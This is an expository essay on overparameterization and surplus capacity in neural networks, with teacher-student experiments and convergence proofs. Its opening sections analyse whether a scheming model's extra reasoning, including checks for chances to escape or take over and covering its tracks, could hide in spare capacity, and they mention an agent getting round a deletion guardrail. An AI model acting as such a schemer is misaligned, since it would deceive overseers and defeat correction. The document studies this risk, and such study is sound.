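# Overparameterization and Surplus Capacity in Trained Neural Networks

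## What surplus capacity is and why it matters for scheming

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers train a network by adjusting these numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. They usually give it many more parameters than it needs to compute the function it learns, which is called overparameterization. The extra parameters make training easier and often don't harm performance on new data, but they may also leave room for the network to compute other things. Some AI safety researchers worry about a model that performs well in training only as a means to gaining power later. Such a model would have to do some reasoning that a straightforward model can skip. If large networks have spare capacity, that reasoning might take almost nothing away from the model's other computation. But "spare capacity"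 can mean several different things, and a network can have one of them without the others.

### A network with nine parameters

The XOR function is a standard small test case. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A small network for it has a hidden layer of two units followed by an output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a number of its own (a bias), and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule that goes by the name ReLU. The output unit multiplies the two results by weights, adds them and adds a last bias. That makes four incoming weights, two hidden biases, two outgoing weights and an output bias, nine parameters in all. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, give values that work, and in the simplest version the network computes

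ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ½

which comes to +½ when the inputs differ and −½ when they match.

Width is the number of units in a layer, here two. Depth is the number of layers applied one after another. A layer cannot start until the layer before it has finished, so depth limits how many serial steps (computations that must wait for an earlier result) fit in one pass through the network.

Training normally starts with random parameter values and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter slightly in that direction and repeats. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss fades towards zero.

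This can fail even on XOR. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained nine-parameter networks of this kind from 1,000 random starting points, and 296 reached a very strict target loss. Those 296 fell into six types, which all give the right answers on the four training inputs but disagree elsewhere. At the centre of the square that the four inputs form, three types answer "same" and three answer "different", and the training data don't determine which is right. Inductive bias is whatever makes training select one solution over others that fit equally well. There was clearly some here, since two of the six types account for 171 of the 296 networks. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) makes the general point that once parameters outnumber data points, there are usually infinitely many settings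 that fit, and the open question is which of them the training method picks. The same question arises with scheming, because a schemer and an honest model could give the same answers all through training.

### Four kinds of surplus

A network is most often called "overparameterized" when it has enough parameters to fit its training set exactly, even with random labels. Many writers instead compare the number of parameters with the number of examples, and they do so in different ways. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) distinguishes networks with more parameters than data points, networks whose width alone exceeds the number of data points, and networks far wider than any used in practice. *Over-parameterization* (2022) objects to such counts because anyone can inflate the number of examples by adding near-duplicates. It also objects to using the word for any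 model that fits its data, since a straight line that happens to separate two groups of points would then qualify. Requiring a model to fit random labels excludes the straight line, which can fit some labellings of four points but not XOR.

The other common comparison is with the function the network computes. In this sense, a network is overparameterized when it is wider than the smallest network of the same design that computes the same function. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* and call this sense "related but distinct" from the comparison with data. The smallest width depends on the design. XOR takes two hidden units in the network above, but four in the one that *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) analyses, where training adjusts only the first layer.

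With two hidden units, the XOR network can reproduce all sixteen ways of labelling its four inputs, so it is overparameterized relative to its data, but not relative to its function, because a single hidden unit cannot compute XOR. Suppose a wider network with ten hidden units (41 parameters) computes exactly the same function, and its training set is a thousand points scattered over the square. This network has far more width than its function needs, but it could not fit a thousand random labels, because its hidden units divide the plane along ten straight lines into at most 56 pieces, and within each piece the answer can flip only across one further straight line.

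Even the narrowest network that can give the right answers has most of its storage to spare. At 32 bits per parameter, its nine parameters take up 288 bits, while the right answers for its four inputs take up four. Every parameter in the formula above is 1, −1, 0 or −½, so two bits per parameter, or 18 bits in total, would be enough.

Surplus capacity can also take the form of extra serial steps. The ten-unit network has eight more hidden units than it needs, but it has no spare step because it must still finish its hidden layer before it can produce an output. A network with two hidden units gains a spare step if we add a second hidden layer with a single unit that sums their results and passes on the total. The function stays the same and neither layer could be narrower, but the network now takes one more step than XOR requires. A very wide network can therefore still have too few steps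 for reasoning that has to run in sequence.

These examples are exact in a way that real networks are not. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) points out that the settings from which one can remove units without changing the function at all form a set of measure zero: a random draw would essentially never hit one. Useful measures therefore need a tolerance. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, build one into what they call the effective parameter count. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space in which the network's outputs on the training data stay within ε (in mean squared difference) of the outputs it has now. Then

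N_eff(ε) = 2 ε · d/dε log V(ε)

In the simplest case, some parameters can vary freely and each of the others adds a quadratic penalty when it changes. The volume is then proportional to ε raised to half the number of parameters that matter, and the formula gives that number. In the XOR network, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. Each of the two hidden units therefore has a free direction, so the effective parameter count is at most seven out of nine. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to choose ε is an open problem. One option they suggest is to base it on the variation between training runs that differ only in their random initialization.

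Surplus capacity means the parameters, bits of storage or steps of computation that a trained network has beyond what its training performance requires. Anyone measuring it has to specify which of these they are counting.

### What a schemer has to do

Scheming, which much of the literature calls deceptive alignment, means performing well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives three conditions for it: the model understands that it is in training and what training rewards; it cares about consequences beyond the episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes it to optimize; and it aims at reward because it expects this to bring more power later, for itself or for other AIs. Some recent work uses the word more loosely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), for example, applies it to any covert pursuit of misaligned goals, such as a coding agent getting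 round a guardrail against deleting files. This section uses the narrower sense, because an agent like that need not have any plan about its own training.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods, while the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that scheming is the default outcome.

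When given a task, a model that directly pursues the goal training specifies works on it, while a schemer first has to reason from its own distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well on the task. The schemer also has to check, often enough and accurately enough, whether the time has come to escape or take over, even though its overseers may be planting false opportunities to catch it. If it commits sabotage in the meantime, it has to cover its tracks as well. Carlsmith treats this last part as optional, and thinks it would add substantially to the schemer's extra work.

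The extra computation at run time is the speed cost of scheming. *Deception I ain't got time for that* concludes that a training process that favours programs using less computation may be less likely to select deceptive ones. Whether this works depends partly on how much extra computation scheming needs. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that the initial decision alone would take a tenth of a percent of a hypothetical network's computation. It also depends on slack, the size of the differences in performance or efficiency that training is too weak or too noisy to select on. If the extra computation falls within the slack, it won't lead training to select against scheming.

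### The spare-room argument

Surplus capacity gives a reason to think the cost does fall within the slack. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Surplus capacity helps training, so developers build networks larger than the final function needs.
2. Trained networks therefore normally keep some surplus capacity.
3. A schemer's extra reasoning can therefore run in the surplus, where it displaces nothing useful.
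4. Training therefore exerts little pressure against that reasoning.

Premise 1 is the easiest to test. Researchers can train networks of different widths on the same task and measure how many reach a low loss, how quickly they reach it, and how well each network does on new data.

Premise 2 does not follow automatically, because capacity that helps early in training could be used up by the end, especially when there is a lot of training data. The relevant evidence is how much information a trained model stores compared with how much it could store, and how many weights or layers engineers can remove before performance drops.

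The kind of surplus matters for premise 3. A network with millions of spare weights but no spare serial steps may be unable to carry out a chain of reasoning that must finish before work on the task begins. Whether this is a problem depends on how many steps the reasoning takes, whether it can run alongside the ordinary work, and whether a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" once instead of deriving it again each time. Storing it would save steps but use parameters or some other memory.

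Premise 4 could be false even if premise 3 is true. Weight decay acts on every weight, including those that don't interfere with other computation, so it can put pressure on machinery that displaces nothing. One could test premise 4 by checking whether networks lose computation that their task does not need, and how small a difference in efficiency can affect training.

If all four premises hold, they remove one obstacle to scheming, but they give no reason to expect training to favor it. Carlsmith notes that if advantages and disadvantages of this size are indistinguishable from noise, one's estimate of how likely scheming is depends on one's prior.

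### Redundant and idle computation

Premise 3 requires capacity that is free for a new use, and not everything that looks surplus is free. Redundant computation duplicates or backs up other computation, so removing it alone changes little. It is easy to add to the XOR network with an operation that Sareen and colleagues describe, which copies a hidden unit and divides its outgoing weight among the copies. Replacing the first unit with three copies, each with an outgoing weight of one third, leaves the function unchanged. If any one copy is deleted, the network still classifies all four inputs correctly, though the output for (1, 0) falls from ½ to 1/6. If two are deleted, that output falls to −1/6, which is wrong. Each copy therefore looks dispensable when tested alone, but only one can be removed without error unless the remaining weights change. Training could free two copies by moving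 the whole outgoing weight onto the third. This would not change the loss, because any division that adds up to one gives the same function, but for the same reason the loss gives training no incentive to do it.

Testing units one at a time can also miss surplus. Theiss and colleagues' catalogue includes groups of units that cancel each other out. If we add two identical units to the XOR network, one with an outgoing weight of +1 and the other with −1, removing either one can make the network's answers wrong, but removing both changes nothing.

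Redundancy in language models is less tidy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies the effects of removing an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Other parts of the model partly make up for the loss, and roughly 40% of the units in the final layer of ordinary units change their contribution to the output. Those units presumably have other functions, so their ability to act as a backup doesn't mean they are otherwise unused.

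Idle computation is computation that the weights can perform but that no training input uses. For example, if we add the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) to the XOR network, it outputs zero on all four inputs, so its outgoing weight can take any value without affecting the loss. The unit would still switch on at (2, 2). Trained networks contain something similar. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment on a model 50,000 steps into a million-step training run. The experimenters masked the hidden units that were silent across a batch of 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and accuracy over the course of training showed no statistical difference from runs without the mask.

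A batch is only a sample, though, and a unit that is inactive on some inputs may be essential for others. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) distinguishes parameters that can be removed only for particular inputs from those that can be removed across all the data. If a language model uses some weights only for Portuguese, overwriting them would not affect its loss on an English sentence but would raise its loss on Portuguese text. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) likewise distinguishes general redundancy from redundancy for a given task. It classed 85% of neurons in two early language models, BERT and XLNet, as redundant across the network, and found that at least 92% could be removed when only one downstream task mattered. The task-specific figure overstates the surplus capacity of a general-purpose model.

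Completely idle units can be repurposed without displacing any existing computation, but gradient descent has trouble using them. If a unit outputs zero on every training input, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and only weight decay changes it. A schemer's decision to perform well could not be computed in such units, because it has to run on training inputs to produce the good performance. Neither could regular checks for whether an opportunity has arrived. Plans for what to do after one arrives could stay idle throughout training, but only if something other than the training signal on those plans had put them there.

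## How extra width makes good solutions easier to reach

Researchers can most easily judge whether surplus capacity helps training when they already know the smallest network that solves the task. In a teacher-student experiment, they fix the weights of a small network, the teacher, and train a second network of the same design, the student, to reproduce its outputs. A student with as many hidden neurons as the teacher can match it exactly by copying each one, so any failure to match it is a failure of training. If no smaller network computes the teacher's function, any additional neurons in the student are surplus relative to that function.

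These experiments often use fresh random inputs at every step, or average the loss over all possible inputs. The student then has no fixed training set to memorize, which separates overparameterization relative to the function from overparameterization relative to the data.

### Students that get stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained students of the form

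ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x)

where x is a list of normally distributed inputs and w₁ to wₙ are the neurons' incoming weights, the only numbers that training adjusts. The teacher has the same form with k neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The loss is half the mean squared difference between the two outputs over all inputs, which a formula gives exactly.

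Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can end in a local minimum, a point where no small change lowers the loss. A local minimum is spurious, or poor, if the loss is lower somewhere else. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for every combination of widths up to 20. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a poor local minimum.

| Neurons in the teacher | Student of equal width | One extra neuron | Two or more extra neurons |
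|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tried |
| 20 | 94% | not tried | not tried |

One extra neuron nearly eliminates the problem for a ten-neuron teacher but only halves it for a nineteen-neuron teacher. Two extra neurons were always enough in this range. However, the failure rate with one extra neuron rises so steeply with teacher size that I would not expect two to suffice for much larger teachers, though the experiments don't settle this.

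The stuck runs had ended very close to true local minima and were not just training slowly. A program with guaranteed numerical precision proved this for each type of endpoint by checking that the gradient was almost zero and that the loss curved upwards in every direction. With six neurons, all three stuck runs ended in essentially the same place. Five student neurons each roughly match one teacher neuron, and each also carries about 0.31 of the sixth teacher neuron's direction. The remaining student neuron, which should have copied the sixth, points partly away from it. The five together compensate for the missing copy, and any small change to this arrangement raises the loss.

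The poor minima are only relatively poor. With a ten-neuron teacher, their average loss is 0.022, compared with about 1.7 for a student that always outputs the teacher's average. Students stuck at these minima have removed almost 99% of that error, but further training can't remove the rest.

### Why one more neuron can free a stuck student

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) investigates the reason in the same setting. When a student is in a poor minimum, one of its neurons can be split into two that point the same way and add up to the original, without changing the function or the loss. Safran et al. prove that the student is then at a saddle point, where at least one direction lowers the loss, provided the sizes of the neurons meet a condition they checked empirically. Moving both halves together only repeats moves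 the single neuron already had, none of which lowered the loss. Lowering it must therefore involve moving the two halves differently, which the narrower student could not do.

This explains the effect of a single extra neuron. Convergence proofs for very wide networks can't explain it because they require far more width. The explanation doesn't guarantee that training succeeds, since the wider student may have other poor minima, as the 49.1% in the table shows.

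The extra neuron also has a drawback. When student and teacher have equal width, the loss around each perfect solution curves upwards in every direction, with a curvature of at least 0.09. Safran and colleagues prove that this is no longer true after adding even one neuron. Any perfect solution in which no neuron has shrunk to zero then has points arbitrarily close to it where the loss curves downwards in some direction. In most directions, the gradient still points towards the solution strongly enough for gradient descent to make progress.

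Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that one extra neuron may not be enough even when the teacher network has only four. Students with five neurons reached a perfect solution from only a fraction of 50 random starts, whereas students with 45 did so consistently. With three hidden layers, slightly wider students typically failed and much wider ones again succeeded. Safran and Shamir, by contrast, found no poor minima for teachers with fewer than six neurons, so the number of extra neurons needed depends on the network's design and the task.

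Şimşek and colleagues explain this geometrically. A four-neuron student has 4! = 24 isolated perfect solutions, one for each order of its neurons. Adding one neuron joins them all into a single connected set. A neuron with zero outgoing weight can change its incoming weights freely until they match those of a second neuron. The second neuron's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the first, which leaves the second free to move in turn. The student can therefore reorder its neurons without the loss rising.

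The same symmetries turn each imperfect resting point of a narrower network into families of saddles in the wider one. Gradients near a saddle are small, so training can linger there. Şimşek and colleagues count the flat pieces that make up the set of saddles and the set of perfect solutions. The saddle pieces far outnumber the solution pieces when there are few extra neurons, and the order reverses when there are many. This reversal fits the contrast between five and 45 neurons, although a count of pieces doesn't determine how likely gradient descent is to reach any of them.

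### Splitting a neuron changes the curvature

Extra width might also speed up the last part of training for student networks that would have reached a good solution without it. Sareen and colleagues develop this idea using the curvature (second derivative) of the loss.

Near a minimum, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum along a weight by 1 − ηh, where h is the loss's curvature along that weight. A step size above 2/h therefore makes the distance grow. Suppose two weights have curvatures 1 and 16. The steeper one limits the step size to less than ⅛, which makes progress slow along the shallower one. With the best fixed step size, gradient descent needs 56 steps to cut the distance by a factor of 1,000. If both curvatures were 4, a step size of ¼ would reach the minimum in one step. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number.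 It is 16 in the first case and 1 in the second, and gradient descent converges faster when it is lower.

For a whole network, the second derivatives form a matrix H, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. We can see how splitting affects these curvatures using a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight. We split it as in the XOR example, but into four copies, each with the same incoming weight and a quarter of the outgoing weight. For small changes to these weights, the network's output depends only on the sum of the four outgoing weights and the average of the four incoming ones.

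Moving each of the four outgoing weights by ½ covers a total distance of 1 in the new parameter space and changes their sum by 2. The loss rises as much as if the original outgoing weight had moved by 2, which is four times the rise for a move of 1, so the curvature is four times what it was. Moving each of the four incoming weights by ½ instead changes their average by only ½, so the curvature is a quarter of what it was.

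Sareen and colleagues prove the general version. At a perfect solution, the Hessian after splitting is H′ = BᵀHB, where B converts changes in the new weights into equivalent changes in the old ones. The product of two matrices has the same nonzero eigenvalues in either order, so H′ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as HK, where K = BBᵀ. The matrix K is diagonal, and for an even split into m copies, its entry is m for each weight that the copies divide among them, 1/m for each weight that every copy keeps in full, and 1 for all other weights. Rescaling a problem with a diagonal matrix to even out its curvatures is a standard technique called diagonal preconditioning. Popular optimizers such as Adam do something similar by giving each weight its own step size.

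The effect depends on which weight was steep to begin with. Assume for simplicity that the two weights don't interact, and write the curvature of the outgoing weight first:

- (1, 16) becomes (4, 4) after a four-way split. The condition number falls from 16 to 1.
- (16, 1) becomes (64, ¼). The condition number rises from 16 to 256, and cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 now takes about 885 steps.

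The even split multiplies one curvature by 4 and divides the other by 4, so their product stays at 16. The split can still spread the curvature more evenly. In the first case, the sum falls from 17 to 8, and four copies is the best possible number. In the second case, no split of this kind helps.

Diagonal rescaling, which stretches or compresses each weight separately, also helps less when weights interact. If the steep and shallow directions each mix two weights equally, rescaling the weights cannot separate those directions. Sareen and colleagues measured the 1,000 steepest directions in three trained networks and found that these concentrate on fewer weights than random directions would, most clearly for the very steepest, so diagonal rescaling may still help somewhat.

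In a ReLU network, the copies can instead divide the incoming weight and keep the full outgoing weight, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for positive c. This also turns (16, 1) into (4, 4). But the rescaling from the XOR example, which doubles a neuron's incoming weight and halves its outgoing weight, turns (1, 16) into (4, 4) without extra neurons. So in ReLU networks, splitting a neuron evenly gives no better curvatures than rescaling does. The argument is stronger for activations such as the S-shaped sigmoid, which don't permit rescaling.

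The theorem also does not establish which solution training finds. Sareen and colleagues call their analysis an existence result, meaning it shows that a wider network has some better-conditioned solutions, along with worse ones. They expect training to favour the better ones because the others are harder to reach and to settle into.

### The chance of starting near a solution

The second part of their argument concerns how much of the parameter space lies close to a perfect solution. Let Pₙ be the probability that a random starting point for a network with n neurons already has a loss below ε. Sareen and colleagues derive the bound

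Pₙ₊₁ / Pₙ ≥ 0.156 · ‖w‖₁ · (n+1)² · ((n+1)/n)ⁿ · (ε/C)^¼

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights in the narrower solution and C limits how fast the loss rises along one nearly flat direction that splitting creates. The extra neuron multiplies the number of ways to order the neurons by n + 1. It also turns each solution into a line of solutions, because two copies can share an outgoing weight in any proportion. Against this, the wider network has two more parameters that must come out right, which is where the factor containing ε comes from.

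If ‖w‖₁ = C = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the right-hand side passes 1 at n = 15. Adding a neuron therefore provably raises the probability for a function that needs at least 15 neurons. For smaller n the bound is inconclusive, because it counts only the solutions that arise from splitting one neuron.

The derivation covers only networks with one input and one output, and it assumes that the narrower solution's weights fit inside the wider network's starting range. It also assumes that the narrower network has no flat directions, which is true only of a network with exactly the required width. The bound is therefore proven only for the first extra neuron. It plausibly holds for further neurons too, but the proof does not cover them.

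More importantly, the probabilities are minute. In the example with 15 neurons, P₁₅ is around 10⁻⁹⁹ if the determinant of the Hessian is 1. No training run starts near a solution by luck, with or without an extra neuron. The bound is useful only as a sign that solutions take up a growing share of the region where training begins. The argument still doesn't connect that share to how often gradient descent succeeds.

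### Experiments with wider students

Sareen and colleagues first checked the curvature formula by training small student networks to zero loss. They used an activation function for which splitting and cancelling account for all perfect solutions. The predicted curvatures matched the measured ones to within 0.2%, and summary measures of the whole Hessian matched to within 0.03%.

Larger experiments tested whether wider students end up with better curvature. In the experiments on plain layered networks (MLPs), the students were up to 16 times as wide as their teachers. They were trained with both ReLU and sigmoid activations and with two optimizers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent. The condition number, the largest curvature and the number of steps to convergence all fell steadily as width grew, in networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

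They found similar improvements in two more realistic designs. The first was a convolutional network for image recognition, where the teacher had 32 channels and the students had up to 256. The second was a small transformer, the design behind current language models, which predicted the text of *Alice in Wonderland* one character at a time. Its teacher had width 32 and its students went up to 128. Conditioning also improved with width when networks learned from data instead of a teacher, both on house prices and on a standard set of small images. The networks trained on those images could not fit their training data completely, so the trend doesn't seem to require a perfect fit.

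These results support the claim that wider networks train in fewer steps, at least on small tasks, but the cause is less clear. Rescaling already gives narrow ReLU networks access to the same curvatures as even splits, yet the ReLU networks also improved with width. Something else about width probably contributes, such as which solutions training tends to reach. Fewer steps may not mean less computation, because each training step requires more operations in a wider network.

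### Where extra neurons slow training down

In the simplest teacher-student task, where the teacher has one ReLU neuron, extra student neurons make the final stage of convergence far slower. Xu and Du (2023) studied this task with normally distributed inputs in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*. Earlier work had shown that a student with one neuron converges exponentially, with a loss after time t of at most a constant multiple of e^(−ct) for some positive constant c. Xu and Du prove that with two or more neurons, the loss falls only in proportion to 1/t³.

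The gap widens as training goes on. Each further millionfold reduction adds the same amount of training time for the one-neuron student, but multiplies the total training time by 100 for the wider student.

The simplest case shows why. Two student neurons lie symmetrically on either side of the teacher's direction, so their sideways parts cancel in the sum. The sum quickly reaches the right length, but the two neurons still point apart by a small sideways deviation d. The loss depends on d only through d³, so the gradient that reduces d is proportional to d² and shrinks much faster than d does. As a result, d shrinks like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³. This problem cannot arise with a single student neuron, because there is no second neuron for it to point away from.

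Training avoids the slow rate from some starting points, such as those where all student neurons are identical, but a random start has zero probability of producing one. The proof requires extremely small starting weights, below a limit that shrinks as n⁻⁴²²⁶ for n student neurons. Xu and Du saw the same slow-down in simulations with ordinary small weights, at every width above one that they tried.

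Sareen and colleagues' measurements are compatible with extra neurons improving the measured curvatures and speeding up most of training while slowing the last stretch. The condition number they used leaves out directions with zero curvature, and the direction in which two copies drift apart has exactly zero curvature at the solution. They also stopped the MLP runs once the loss fell below 0.00005, so their step counts would not include any slow tail beyond that point.

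How much the slow final stage of training matters depends on the task. A one-neuron student has no poor minima to avoid here, so surplus width has the least to offer in this setting. With ten or twenty teacher neurons, a student without surplus width usually converges to a poor minimum, so its faster final stage is of little use. Developers who stop training well short of a perfect fit never reach the slow stage.

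### Extra layers that add no expressive power

Depth can also help training without enlarging the set of functions a network can compute. The clearest example is consecutive linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs with no ReLU afterwards. Two such layers can compute only what a single one could.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) show in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* that a redundant layer still changes how gradient descent moves. In the simplest example, they write a linear model's weight vector w as the product of a vector and a single extra number. If both start near zero, gradient descent on the pair behaves like gradient descent on w with an adaptive step size and momentum, a tendency to keep moving in directions already taken.

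Whether extra linear layers speed up training depends on the loss. On a regression task with 2,565 examples, and with the step size tuned separately for each model, they sped up training considerably when the loss was the fourth power of the error, but slowed it slightly with the usual squared error. In a small image-recognition network, replacing certain weight matrices with products of two matrices increased the parameter count by about 15% and made training considerably faster. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents this method as a practical way to speed up training in non-linear networks.

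The width of the added layers made almost no difference, with one neuron working about as well as 100. More depth did not always help, since an eight-layer linear network with small starting weights seemed stuck even after 100,000 steps. Multiplying the linear layers together after training turns them back into one layer without any loss. The surplus layers therefore help training but never give the network an extra serial step to reason with.

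### What the extra neurons end up doing

In a student that has matched its teacher perfectly, the extra neurons either help copy a teacher neuron or cancel each other out. When Sareen and colleagues trained a ten-neuron student on a two-neuron teacher, eight of the student's neurons formed two groups. Within each group, every neuron had the same incoming weight as one teacher neuron, and the group's outgoing weights added up to that teacher neuron's outgoing weight, 10 for one group and 8 for the other. The last two neurons cancelled each other out. In a three-neuron student, one neuron copied a teacher neuron exactly and the other two together copied the second, with outgoing weights of 6.62 and 3.38.

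Şimşek and colleagues prove that, for certain smooth activation functions and training data that cover the whole input space, every neuron in a perfect student either copies a teacher neuron or belongs to a group with identical incoming weights whose outgoing weights sum to zero. A group can be a single neuron with zero outgoing weight. In Safran and Shamir's setting, no group can cancel because all outgoing weights equal 1. Safran and colleagues show that every neuron in a perfect student is then a teacher neuron scaled by a factor from 0 to 1, and that the factors for each teacher neuron add up to 1.

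The copies are redundant. Merging each group into one neuron and deleting the neurons that cancel out would recover the teacher exactly. This is a simple form of the pruning that engineers apply to trained networks.

It is less clear whether training could put the extra neurons to new use. If two neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients, so gradient descent alone never separates them. Sareen and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason networks that have learned one task can struggle to learn another. However, exact duplicates are unlikely after a random start. Şimşek and colleagues prove that if no two neurons start out identical, gradient descent with infinitely small steps never makes any two identical in finite time. Copies that share incoming weights but have different outgoing weights, such as the pair with outgoing weights 6.62 and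 3.38, generally receive different gradients when the task changes and can move apart.

These students also could not compute anything else that affected their output without raising the loss. Their inputs could fall anywhere, so the loss would have registered any deviation from the teacher over a region of the input space. Real training data leave most possible inputs untested, which makes idle computation possible.

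## Very wide networks whose weights barely move

A network with a finite training set only has to produce the right output on n examples, unlike a student that trains on endless fresh inputs. If the network is wide enough, gradient descent provably fits all n examples, even when the labels are random. The proofs concern overparameterization relative to the data, and most rely on the fact that no weight in a very wide network has to move far from its random starting value.

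### From gradients to errors

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave a short version of the argument. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘ ReLU(wₘ·x)]

Each output weight a is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Training adjusts only the incoming weights w, which start as random draws from a normal distribution. All inputs have length 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the n training examples.

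Write uᵢ for the network's output on example i, yᵢ for the label, and rᵢ = uᵢ − yᵢ for the error, or residual. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is an n × n matrix that compares the gradients of these outputs:

Kᵢⱼ = Σ (∂uᵢ/∂w)(∂uⱼ/∂w), with one term for each trainable weight

If Kᵢⱼ is large, a training step that raises the output on example j also raises it on example i. In this network, the gradient of uᵢ with respect to one neuron's incoming weights is ±xᵢ/√m if the neuron is active on xᵢ, and zero otherwise. Kᵢⱼ is therefore xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons active on both examples.

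When gradient descent takes very small steps, each weight changes at the rate −Σⱼ rⱼ ∂uⱼ/∂w. Multiplying this by ∂uᵢ/∂w and adding up over all weights gives the rate at which output i changes. Since the labels are constant, the errors follow

dr/dt = −K r

The weights now enter this equation only through K, which may change as they move. If K stayed constant, the errors would decay exponentially along each eigenvector of K, at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue.

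Suppose two training inputs are at an angle of 60°. Half of all random neurons are active on any one input and a third are active on both, so for a very wide network the diagonal entries are ½ and the other two are cos 60° × ⅓ = 1/6. The eigenvalues are ⅔ and ⅓. The average of the two errors shrinks like e^(−2t/3), and the difference between them like e^(−t/3). If the inputs were only 1° apart, the smaller eigenvalue would be about 0.003, and the network would take more than a hundred times as long to learn to treat them differently.

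In general, the total squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If λ is zero, this bound does not guarantee any decrease in the error. Du and colleagues prove that λ is positive at infinite width if no two inputs are parallel. At any width, a positive λ requires at least as many trainable weights as training examples, because the rank of K cannot exceed the number of weights.

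### Why width holds the kernel still

Each neuron affects the output through the factor 1/√m, so the gradient on its incoming weights carries the same factor. As long as the errors decay exponentially, the total distance a neuron travels is at most a constant times

√n · ‖r(0)‖ / (λ₀ √m)

where ‖r(0)‖ is the overall size of the initial errors and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. Quadrupling the width halves this distance. The output can still change as much as it needs to, because m neurons that each move by about 1/√m, and each count with a factor of 1/√m, together change it by about 1.

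The kernel K changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some training example. A neuron whose weights w move by at most R can switch for an example x only if w·x started within R of zero, which happens with probability at most 0.8R. If all the weights move only a little, few neurons switch and K stays close to its initial value.

Du and colleagues use a proof by contradiction to avoid an apparent circularity, in which the small movements depend on a stable kernel and the stable kernel depends on small movements. They suppose that some neuron eventually moves by R and examine the first time this happens. The kernel has been stable until then, so the distance bound applies. In a wide enough network, that bound is smaller than R, which contradicts the supposition that a neuron has moved by R.

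Their theorem covers bounded labels and inputs of which no two are parallel. If the width is at least of order

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³)

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, the squared error at time t is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its initial value. The sixth power arises because the kernel has n² entries. Keeping all of them close to their initial values requires R to be of order λ₀δ/n², while the distance bound is of order n/(λ₀√(mδ)). Requiring the distance to be smaller than R gives the width. Gradient descent with a small but finite step size needs the same width.

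Du and colleagues also trained such networks on 1,000 random points with random labels. The wider ones trained faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and the largest movement of any neuron was smaller.

### How much width the proofs need

Early proofs for deep networks needed even more width. The proof by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song requires the number of neurons per layer to grow as n²⁴. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced this to n⁸ by using a tighter lower bound on the gradient and a better estimate of how far the weights travel during training.

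Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, returned to networks with one hidden layer and counted parameters instead of neurons. With smooth activation functions and typical data, about n² parameters are enough. For ReLU, their bound is n⁴/d², where d is the number of input values. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, lowered the requirement to roughly n times the number of outputs. They also proved that fewer parameters are not enough for some sets of labels.

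The table applies these bounds to a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, an image-recognition dataset with 50,000 training images, 3,072 input values per image and ten classes. It sets all unknown constants and other factors to 1.

| Proof | Network | Requirement | For 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | Deep, ReLU | n²⁴ neurons per layer | 6 × 10¹¹² |
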